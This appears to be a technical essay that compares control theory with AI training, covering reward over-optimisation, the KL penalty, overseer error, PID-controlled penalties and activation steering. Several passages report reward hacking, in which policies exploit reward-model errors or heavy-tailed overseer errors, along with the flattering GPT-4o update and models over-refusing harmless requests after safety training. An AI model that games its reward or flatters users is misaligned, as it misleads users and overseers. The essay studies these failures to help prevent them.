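With variances of 9 and 1, nine-tenths of the gain is real. In the amplifier, L/(1 + L) is also nine-tenths at the best loop gain. But noise of this kind would never make true quality fall as the score rises, so it can't explain the curves. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the policy moving towards outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. An amplifier's feedback network has no equivalent fault as long as the signal stays within its normal range.

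More preference data should allow stronger optimisation, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much stronger. They prove that, in a simplified model, the greatest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(K, ln M)

where K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons. A developer should therefore let K grow in proportion to the logarithm of M. Allowing less wastes data, and allowing more risks over-optimisation.

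Under this formula, peak quality grows slowly with the amount of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40 per cent. In experiments with error-free preferences, the formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

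Some training runs go wrong much sooner than these curves suggest. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on questions it had not seen, while the training reward rose. Its answers became 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a small set of 84 questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run.

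A developer who tracks only the average success rate can also overlook the damage. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies that succeeded more often at their task during training, while one failure that the visual reward missed became more common.

Over-optimisation requires errors in the reward that favour some answers over others. Learned reward models almost certainly have some, but how soon they matter varies a great deal. Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward is a learned model, which goes too far if it means that every error in the reward eventually lowers quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the top-scoring one does no harm.

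Since reward models fail on unfamiliar outputs, developers can collect new ratings as the policy changes and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k such rounds adds an improvement proportional to ln k, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from retraining. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to overrate answers containing apologies, and proposes continuously adapting the reward model to the policy's internal states.

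### When a KL penalty fails

Developers use the KL penalty partly to limit this damage. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked no better than stopping training early, since true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings, and Lambert says a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the overseer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A policy can then behave almost exactly like the reference policy and still earn an enormous average score, by very occasionally producing an output that the overseer wildly overrates.

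Suppose that, under the reference policy, the probability that the overseer overrates an output by more than t points is 1/t². The reference policy then produces an output overrated by more than 10,000 points once in 100 million attempts. A new policy that does so once in a thousand attempts gains at least 10 points in average rating, and is only about 0.01 nats from the reference policy. It could gain the same 10 points by producing outputs overrated by more than a million points once in 100,000 attempts, which would take only about 0.00015 nats. With still larger errors, the same gain is possible at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, without any improvement in true quality.

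The trick does not work if large errors are rare enough. If the probability of an error larger than t is e^(−t), the same 10 points require a move of about 10 nats in either case. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed in this way and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit, if quality has no upper limit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models for heavy tails and mostly found scores that looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. It also searched for inputs that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. The highest-scoring input was 1.9 points above average, but a language model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it once in 100 answers would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

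The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. A developer can also rule them out by capping the score. The more serious problem is that the reassuring result assumes an overseer's errors are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably not true of real overseers, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

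### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Lambert cites a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". The model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment of the cause. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Training made highly rated answers more likely, as intended, but the ratings were a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted.

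The tests before release missed the problem because they had much the same blind spot. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. These users liked the model, as one would expect if it had learned to please them. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released it.

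By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it began restoring the old version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not publish a test of each, so the thumbs-up reward may not have been the main cause. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, still called including thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

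### How accurate are overseers?

Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model had to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The best model averaged 84.1 per cent. It scored 96.7 per cent on safety but 66.3 per cent on judging whether an answer followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". A policy trained against that model would get unreliable feedback on such instructions, even though a user can easily check whether they were followed.

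A good benchmark score is also only a rough guide to how well a reward model will work in training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared rankings of reward models on three benchmarks of personal preferences with the results of reinforcement learning. The best of the three benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.37 (Spearman's) or 0.48 (weighted tau) with those results, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, which a benchmark's fixed set of answers may not include.

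Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts rated business ideas on six qualities, including innovation and market size. Across two of the three fields, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was below 0.1 for nine of the twelve combinations of field and quality. Some of this disagreement reflects different standards and assumptions, not mistakes. In such cases there may be no single intended behaviour to compare a policy with, whereas Black could always compare his amplifier's output with its input.

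### Combining and checking overseers

An overseer can be less capable than the policy it corrects, because judging can be easier than doing. For example, checking that two numbers multiply to give a third is much easier than finding them. Aouad and colleagues found that reward models with only 0.6 billion parameters could usefully rank the answers of a model with 4 billion. The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as its standard, so the small models had learned to predict another model's preferences. People's preferences may be harder to predict.

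Random errors do limited harm because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel when there are many of them. When Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse about a third of the preferences, peak quality still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way.

Averaging several overseers works for the same reason, but only on errors they do not share. Afrin and Shihab divide each overseer's error into a part common to all of them and a part of its own. With J overseers, the variance of the average error is

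var(common part) + var(individual part)/J

Adding overseers shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged.

Current models share a large part of their error. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 by the same measure. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

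A correlated panel can still be better than one overseer. In the earlier example with variances of 9 and 1, the best loop gain left a variance of 0.90. Averaging nine overseers whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 would reduce that to 0.44, or to 0.11 if their errors were independent.

Using different kinds of overseer may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for judging. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five AI judges gave higher scores than human experts, and averaging the judges' scores would preserve that error.

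*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that both models accepted were false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. The rate of these shared errors depends on each model's own error rate as well as on the correlation, so replacing an overseer with a more independent but less accurate one can increase it.

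Disagreement between overseers cannot reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, the overseers' scores alone cannot reveal such an error, because the scores would be the same if the answers really were that good. Detecting it takes outside evidence, such as an exact test of the answer or a judgement from people. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise warns that chains of AI judges add uncertainty unless the results are checked against something outside the chain. Even outside evidence can mislead if the policy detects that it is being tested.

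A logical check can provide a little of this evidence without anyone knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. They also trained a detector to find shared errors from the models' internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim and about 0.65 on new ones.

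Checking a sample of outputs by hand is more reliable but slow, and AI judges can only partly reduce the work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, statistical correction can at most halve the amount of verified data needed. This limit always applies to the developer of the most capable model, because no more capable AI judge exists.

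## Delay, overshoot and oscillation in repeated correction

An accurate overseer can still make a policy worse if its findings arrive too late. By then the policy may have changed, and a correction for its old error can add to its new one. Delay causes the same problem in an amplifier, and in the 1930s engineers at Bell Laboratories worked out how much delay a feedback loop can have and still remain stable.

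Suppose a signal takes 5 microseconds to go round the loop. A 10-kilohertz tone completes a cycle in 100 microseconds, so it returns only a twentieth of a cycle late, and subtracting it still reduces the original. A 100-kilohertz tone completes a cycle in 10 microseconds, so it returns half a cycle late, with troughs where the original has peaks. Subtracting a trough is the same as adding a peak, so the feedback reinforces the tone, which can grow until the tubes overload, an effect called singing. Black notes that singing usually happened outside the useful range of frequencies, so engineers had to control the loop even at frequencies that carried no calls.

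### How Nyquist explained the singing

Black at first suspected that an amplifier would oscillate whenever a wave came back in step with the original and at least as large. Experiments did not quite fit this rule, so Black took the problem to his colleague Harry Nyquist. According to a recollection that Åström quotes, the papers that patent examiners cited against Black gave a stricter rule, that the loop gain had to be below one. Black's amplifier had a loop gain of 40 to 50 decibels, or roughly 100 to 300.

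Åström also quotes Nyquist's account of the puzzle. If a loop reverses a current and makes it ten times larger, a current of 1 becomes −10 after one trip, 100 after two and −1,000 after three. The total seems certain to grow without limit, yet the amplifiers were stable.

The mistake is to assume that each trip has its full effect at once. In a real circuit, each one takes time to build up, and at any given moment the later ones have barely begun. Nyquist, in *Regeneration Theory* (1932), adds up the trips for a circuit that reverses the signal and contains one capacitor, which slows its response. Apart from a factor that fades with time, the total at time t is proportional to

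1 − Bt + (Bt)²/2 − (Bt)³/6 + …

where B increases with the amplifier's gain. The divisors eventually grow faster than the powers of Bt, so the sum is finite. It equals e^(−Bt), which dies away faster as the gain increases. With a loop gain of 10, a disturbance fades 11 times as fast as it would without feedback.

More capacitors mean more delay. With two equal capacitors, Nyquist's circuit oscillates as the disturbance fades, but no amount of gain makes it sing, or oscillate without dying out. With four, it sings once the loop gain for slow signals reaches 4. At one frequency, each capacitor delays the wave by an eighth of a cycle and divides its size by √2. Together, the four delay it by half a cycle, which puts the inverted feedback back in step with the original wave, and divide its size by 4, which a gain of 4 restores.

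Nyquist's rule extends this reasoning to other circuits. An engineer measures how one trip round the loop changes a wave's size and timing at every frequency, then plots each measurement as a point. The point's distance from the centre gives the change in size, and its direction gives the shift in timing. Joining the points and adding their mirror image makes a closed curve. The amplifier sings if this curve encloses the point for a wave that returns exactly in step and at its original size, and is stable if it does not.

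Black's first guess failed because the curve can pass beyond the critical point without enclosing it, so a wave may come back larger and in step without making the amplifier sing. Such an amplifier can be stable at low gain, sing at moderate gain and become stable again at high gain. In *Relations Between Attenuation and Phase in Feedback Amplifier Design* (1940), Bode advises against such designs because they might sing when the tubes age or while they are warming up.

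Bode also calculated that, for stability, the loop gain has to fall gradually as frequency rises, because a steeper fall makes the returning wave arrive later. As a rough rule, the designer has to control the loop for one octave (a doubling of frequency) beyond the useful band for each 10 decibels of feedback, plus another octave for safety. That makes the controlled range 16 times as wide as the useful band with 30 decibels of feedback, and more than a hundred times as wide with 60.

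### Correction in rounds

A developer who repeatedly tests a model and adjusts its training is also running a loop. Let e(t) be the model's error in round t, positive if it refuses too few requests and negative if it refuses too many. In each round the developer subtracts k times the most recent error they know about, which is d rounds old:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−d)

These corrections accumulate, so the error can shrink to zero, whereas Black's amplifier always left 1/(1 + L) of the distortion. The table shows three runs calculated by hand. In each, the error was 10 in round 0 and in the round before it.

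| Round | k = 0.5, one round late | k = 1.5, one round late | k = 1.5, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | −20 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −2.5 | −12.5 | −1.25 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 17.5 | 0.63 |
| 5 | −1.25 | 36.3 | −0.31 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.63 | −44.4 | −0.08 |
| 8 | 0.63 | −59.4 | 0.04 |

In the middle run, the first correction overshoots, taking the error from 10 to −5. The model now refuses too much, but the developer is still working from the previous error of 10, so they subtract another 15 and the error becomes −20. Without the delay, the same strength of correction halves the size of the error every round.

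At the limit of stability, the error swings for ever without growing or fading. To find this limit, suppose that the swing advances by an angle θ each round. The error then changes from one round to the next by 2 sin(θ/2) times the size of the swing, and this has to equal k. The timing of the correction matches the timing of the change only if θ = π/(2d + 1). The correction strength k must therefore stay below

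2 sin(π/(4d + 2))

and a full swing at the limit takes 4d + 2 rounds. Avoiding any overshoot requires a much smaller k, at most d^d/(d + 1)^(d+1), or 1 if there is no delay.

| Delay in rounds, d | Largest k without overshoot | k must stay below | Rounds per swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 18 |

A developer can avoid the problem by waiting for the result of each correction before making another. With a delay of one round, this means correcting only every second round, but each correction then responds to the model's current error.

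The model is only an illustration, because nobody knows k for a real developer and doubling a change in training may not double its effect. But it shows that a developer can cause growing swings even when its tests are accurate and its correction strength would be safe without the delay.

### Controlling the distance from the reference policy

Some training methods contain explicit controllers. An early example for language models comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style and to summarise text. Runs with the same KL weight, λ, sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target distance and let the training program adjust λ:

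new λ = λ × (1 + 0.1 × error)

The error is the relative difference between the actual KL divergence and the target, limited to ±0.2. If the divergence is 10 per cent above the target, λ rises by 1 per cent. λ never changes by more than 2 per cent per update, so doubling it takes about 35 updates. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful text, 6 for descriptive text and 8 for an experiment with simulated ratings.

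Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller, which responds to the present error. But each update multiplies the previous λ, so the logarithm of λ adds up all the past errors. In that respect it behaves like an integral controller, which responds to accumulated error, and it can overshoot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run with adaptive KL control in which the reward began to fall midway through training. The policy had moved so far from its starting point that the penalty grew large enough to dominate the reward.

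A controller of this kind only keeps the policy at a chosen distance. It does not measure whether the policy is good, and someone still has to choose that distance. Some developers train without a KL penalty, so they have no KL weight to control. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large reasoning projects from 2025 that did this.

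In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human ratings while the policy trained, and often discovered only after a run had finished that the quality of the ratings had declined. They recommended instead collecting a batch of ratings, training the reward model, freezing it while training the policy, and then repeating the process. This is close to waiting for one correction to take effect before making the next.

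Another of their failures turned negative feedback into positive feedback, but delay was not the cause. A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while learning to produce whatever people rated lowest. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota's workers can pull to halt a production line.

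### Penalties that overshoot

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping some quantity, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. The usual method subtracts a multiple of that quantity from the reward. This multiple, the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the quantity is above the limit and falls while it is below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned price. The agent breaks the limit if the multiplier reacts too slowly and becomes overly cautious if it reacts too aggressively.

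Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update is an integral controller:

new multiplier = multiplier + K_I × (cost − limit)

with a minimum of zero. K_I sets how fast the multiplier changes. While the cost is above the limit, the multiplier keeps rising, so it is at its highest just as the cost comes back down to the limit. It then drives the cost too low and has to fall again. The multiplier's swings lag the cost's by a quarter of a cycle. This can happen even if every measurement arrives on time, because the multiplier takes time to change and so does the policy.

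Stooke and colleagues add two terms to make a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, the type that Chang and Geng used to regulate criticism between AI systems. The multiplier becomes K_P times the current excess cost, plus K_I times the accumulated excess, plus K_D times any rise in cost since an earlier measurement. The proportional term falls to zero as soon as the excess does, and the derivative term begins to act before the cost reaches the limit.

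Their derivation shows why the proportional term helps. For a policy with one adjustable weight and a simple limit, it reduces to

e″ + (h + P)e′ + I·e = 0

where e is the excess cost, e′ is its rate of change and e″ is the rate at which e′ changes. The constant h depends on the shape of the reward, I is the strength of the integral term and P is the strength of the proportional term. This is also the equation for a weight on a spring, with h + P as the friction. The excess swings back and forth if (h + P)² is less than 4I. With h = 1 and I = 4 it swings, and adding a proportional term with P = 3 is just enough to stop it.

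Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. With the usual multiplier, costs overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. On one task with a four-legged robot and K_I = 0.01, adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, from 50 to 200. Raising K_I also suppressed the oscillations, but at K_I = 0.1 the penalty swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

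The controller's settings depend on the task. Multiplying every reward by 10 had the same effect on the loop as dividing them by 10. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by continually rescaling the cost's influence on training to match the reward's.

Later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID method and an ordinary multiplier, even after extensive tuning. On one driving task, the PID method reduced the average safety cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the 99th-percentile cost rose from 64 to 83. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the extra terms give developers more settings to tune. In an experiment with several limits at once, *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady.

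The integral term has to stay because it is what removes a persistent violation. *SPPID* (2026) keeps it and includes protection against windup, where the integral term keeps accumulating error that the controller cannot yet correct. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbance and compensates for it directly, because an integral controller lags.

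Developers have also used multipliers to train language models. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) trains a model to be as helpful as possible while a multiplier keeps its harmfulness score below a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that this method makes training unstable and meets the limit only on average over the run. It proposes a fixed penalty, which cannot oscillate but also does not adapt.

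Meeting the limit on average is of little use to a developer who releases only the final model. If the harmfulness score swings between 2 points above the limit and 2 points below, the average meets the limit exactly, but training may stop while the score is above it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with updates that anticipate the next change, so that the final model settles and not just the average. *Pixelis* (2026) also applies PID control to the KL divergence itself, keeping it between 0.10 and 0.20 while training a model that works with images and text.

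### Do models swing between too much and too little refusal?

Refusals can overshoot once and recover within a training run, without lasting oscillation. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes training a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity, for Qwen2.5-14B. The training strengthened refusal of harmful requests, but at first it also raised refusal of harmless ones above the permitted level. A multiplier rose in response, brought refusals of harmless requests back down over the first 150 steps, and then settled.

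The SAVeR² experiments showed a similar pattern across versions of one research model. Safety training made the model refuse harmless requests much more often, and further training only partly reversed the increase.

There is little evidence of swings between released versions of a product. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update isn't an example, because the company restored an old version and did not overshoot in the other direction. Two or three versions would be too few to show an oscillation. In the model of correction rounds, a developer whose findings arrive one version late needs about six versions to complete a swing. Someone would have to test all of them on the same harmful and harmless requests. They would also have to rule out a change in the developer's intentions, since a new version may refuse less because the developer decided it should, not because the correction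 loop is faulty.

### Does less error in one place mean more in another?

Bode also found a limit that applies even to stable loops. At each frequency, feedback multiplies an error by the sensitivity, S, which is the size of 1/(1 + L). Åström gives Bode's integral over all frequencies, ω:

∫ ln S dω = π Σ Re(p) − (π/2) lim sL(s)

The first term on the right adds up the growth rates of any instabilities the system would have without feedback, so it is zero for an amplifier that is stable on its own. The second term contains a limit as the frequency s becomes very large. This term is zero if the loop gain eventually falls faster than 1/ω, as it does in practically any real amplifier. The integral is then zero. Since ln S is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces errors and positive where it increases them, reducing errors at some frequencies requires increasing them at others. Åström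 calls this the waterbed effect.

For example, an amplifier that divides errors by 10 across a band 10 kilohertz wide might multiply them by 1.78 across a separate band 40 kilohertz wide. This was acceptable in Black's amplifier because the increase could fall at frequencies that carried no calls.

The result holds only for a linear system that does not change over time and is stable with feedback connected. The model of correction rounds meets these conditions if k is small enough, and a version of the integral applies to it, with frequency meaning how often a disturbance repeats, measured in rounds. With k = 0.5 and findings one round late, correction reduces a disturbance that repeats every 60 rounds to about a fifth of its size, but doubles one that repeats every six rounds. A developer correcting a policy this way would keep up with slow changes in what users ask for but increase the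 errors caused by faster ones.

The tradeoff between frequency bands in a linear circuit does not explain why fixing one fault in a language model sometimes creates another, because prompts and tasks are not frequencies. A sine wave put into a linear circuit comes out as a sine wave of the same frequency. One mathematical function describes the loop at every frequency, so a change in one band affects the others. No such function connects a model's answers about chemistry with its answers about poetry, and nothing requires the errors in the two subjects to add up to a fixed total.

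Training on one task can reduce performance on another because both depend on the same weights. Chen and colleagues found that the size of the reduction varies with the training method.

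## Correction while the system is running

Black's feedback circuit corrects distortion during a call, whereas a trained model normally runs with fixed weights. If users start asking a kind of question that the overseer never scored, nothing measures how far the answers deviate from what the designers intended, and any deviation continues until someone retrains the model.

The obstacle to correcting a language model while it runs is the lack of a reference signal, rather than its fixed weights. The resistors in Black's feedback network were also fixed, but his circuit could correct the tubes' errors because it compared each output with an input that showed what the output should have been. A language model's output is also fed back, since each new word depends on the words already generated. But the model receives no signal showing the answer its designers wanted, so an early mistake is fed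 back as ordinary text, and no error is computed that could be subtracted.

### A correction that nobody checks

Black's earlier circuit isolated the distortion and subtracted it from the output. It falls between these two cases because it measured the distortion in every call but did not measure the output again after the subtraction. IEEE Cincinnati's *Scanning the Past* calls it a feedforward amplifier and dates its patent to 1928.

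Suppose the main amplifier produces Ax + d, as before. The circuit divides this by k and subtracts the input x. A second amplifier with gain G enlarges what is left, and the circuit subtracts the result from the output:

y = Ax + d − G[(Ax + d)/k − x]

Collecting terms gives

y = [A(1 − G/k) + G]x + (1 − G/k)d

If G equals k, the distortion disappears. If both also equal A, the amplifier loses no gain. Ordinary feedback can't remove all the distortion or preserve all the gain, but it still works well with errors that would spoil the cancellation in this circuit. To reduce distortion by 40 decibels, G must match k to within 1 per cent, or about 0.09 decibels.

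In the 1977 interview published by ETHW, Black said that this circuit had reduced distortion by 40 decibels in the laboratory. In service, engineers allowed an amplifier's gain to vary by half a decibel or more. By the equation, a half-decibel error in G would cut the reduction to about 25 decibels. The same drift in the tubes of a feedback amplifier would change its 40-decibel reduction by only half a decibel. Black recalled that a change of a thousandth of a decibel would lose 6 of the 40 decibels, but by the equation the figure is nearer a tenth of a decibel. The tubes of the time could not hold either tolerance.

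A trained policy is further from feedback than this circuit was, because nothing measures the deviation in a new output. Training measures deviation in a sample of outputs and builds the correction into the weights. If conditions change, the developer has to retrain the model, much as somebody had to keep resetting the current and voltage of Black's tubes.

### Recovering from a mistake

In imitation learning, a policy can perform much worse if it has never learned to recover from its own mistakes. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, a policy trains on recordings of an expert, such as the view from a car and the driver's steering. A good driver seldom strays to the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. If the policy drifts there, it sees images unlike those in its training and is likely to make more mistakes.

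Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in situations the expert visits, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. There are T chances to make that mistake, and it can spoil up to T steps, so the total error can grow in proportion to εT². If the policy has learned to recover, each mistake adds a limited amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to εT.

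When ε is 0.01 and T is 100, these expressions equal 100 and 1. The 100 is an upper limit, reached only if every step goes wrong. A policy that failed permanently after its first mistake would get about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average, still far more than one.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) achieves the slower growth with DAgger (dataset aggregation). *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes the steps. The expert and the current policy share control of the task, and the expert makes each choice with a set probability. The expert then labels every situation reached with the correct action. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats the process.

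The policy therefore learns what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to. The slower growth depends on those mistakes being recoverable, because no expert can give a useful label once a car has gone over a cliff. In Ross and colleagues' tests, DAgger did better than earlier methods on both a racing game, with a human expert, and *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert.

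DAgger's expert corrects the policy only during training, but the finished policy can correct its own driving because each new camera image shows the result of its last action. If the car is too far left, the image shows this and the policy steers right. This feedback loop runs through the road and the camera and doesn't change the policy's weights.

Small errors can be even more damaging when actions are continuous, such as setting the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz et al., 2025) proves that when a simple policy copies a simple expert in this setting, its errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless. For example, if each step enlarges an error by 10 per cent, a deviation of one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. For policies that choose from a fixed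 set of tokens, as language models do, the error grows at most as a power of the number of steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error. For other cases, they identify two alternatives to live interaction. They prove that plain copying avoids the problem if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations, and they find evidence that more sophisticated policies reduce it.

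### Adding a correction to every prompt

A developer can also correct a language model while it runs by changing its activations, which are the numbers each layer computes for each token. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes the usual method, with code safety as the example. The developer runs sets of safe and malicious prompts through the model and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the average activation for the safe prompts minus the average for the malicious ones. When the model handles a new prompt, the developer multiplies this vector by a number called the steering strength and adds the result to the activations at that layer. As with Black's feedback, the underlying system stays the same and the developer can switch the correction off.

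Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers of the model as moments in time and calculate the vectors with a PID controller. If r(k) is the average difference at layer k between the wanted and unwanted examples, the correction at that layer is

u(k) = K_P r(k) + K_I [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_D [r(k) − r(k−1)]

Suppose the difference along one direction is 2.0 at the first layer, 1.5 at the second and 1.0 at the third. With K_P at 1 and the other two constants at 0.05, the correction at the third layer is 1.0 + 0.175 − 0.025, or 1.15. The first term is proportional to the current difference, the second to the sum of earlier differences, and the third to the change from the previous layer. Nguyen and colleagues show that ordinary steering uses only the first term, which leaves a persistent error. The second term removes the part of that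 error that steering can affect, and the third limits overshoot.

They tested the method on toxic language, using 1,000 prompts and a toxicity classifier. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The last column shows how well a separate model, Mistral-7B, predicted the text each model generated.

| Model | Toxic outputs | MMLU | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity of its own text |
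|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 53.1% | 13.98 | 6.68 |
| Gemma2-2B with PID Steering | 0.51% | 51.3% | 15.22 | 7.02 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 65.3% | 9.06 | 5.68 |
| Llama3-8B with PID Steering | 0.72% | 64.5% | 9.56 | 6.08 |

Toxicity as measured by the classifier fell about eightfold in both models, while their MMLU scores fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points. When a language model judged the outputs instead, toxicity was higher and the reduction was smaller, from 13.4 to 2.9 per cent for Gemma and from 15.0 to 4.4 per cent for Llama.

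It is less clear how much the extra PID terms contributed. A similar method with only the proportional term reduced toxicity to 0.68 per cent in Gemma and 1.21 per cent in Llama. Over ten runs, the spread of its results overlapped with that of PID Steering.

Nguyen and colleagues call PID Steering closed-loop, which is true of how they calculate its vectors. After adding a correction at one layer, they measure the difference that remains at the next, averaged over training examples. Once the vectors are ready, the model adds the same ones to every prompt, and nothing measures whether a particular answer is toxic, so a request for a pancake recipe gets the same correction as an insult. Black's feedforward amplifier was closer to feedback in this respect, because it measured the distortion in each call.

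### Why one strength does not suit every prompt

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse the choice of strength in a simplified model, where each stretch of text expresses a single concept and training has worked perfectly. Each possible next word has a number, m, for how much more likely it is after text that expresses the target concept than after text that does not. (It is an average of logarithms.) In this model, steering gives

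new probability = old probability × exp(strength × m) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with 1/λ in place of the strength and the overseer's score in place of m.

Take three possible next words, with m equal to 2, 1 and 0:

| Steering strength | Strongly associated word (m = 2) | Weakly associated word (m = 1) | Unrelated word (m = 0) |
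|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 29% | 70% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 16% | 63% | 21% |
| 4 | 64% | 34% | 2% |
| 6 | 93% | 7% | 0.04% |

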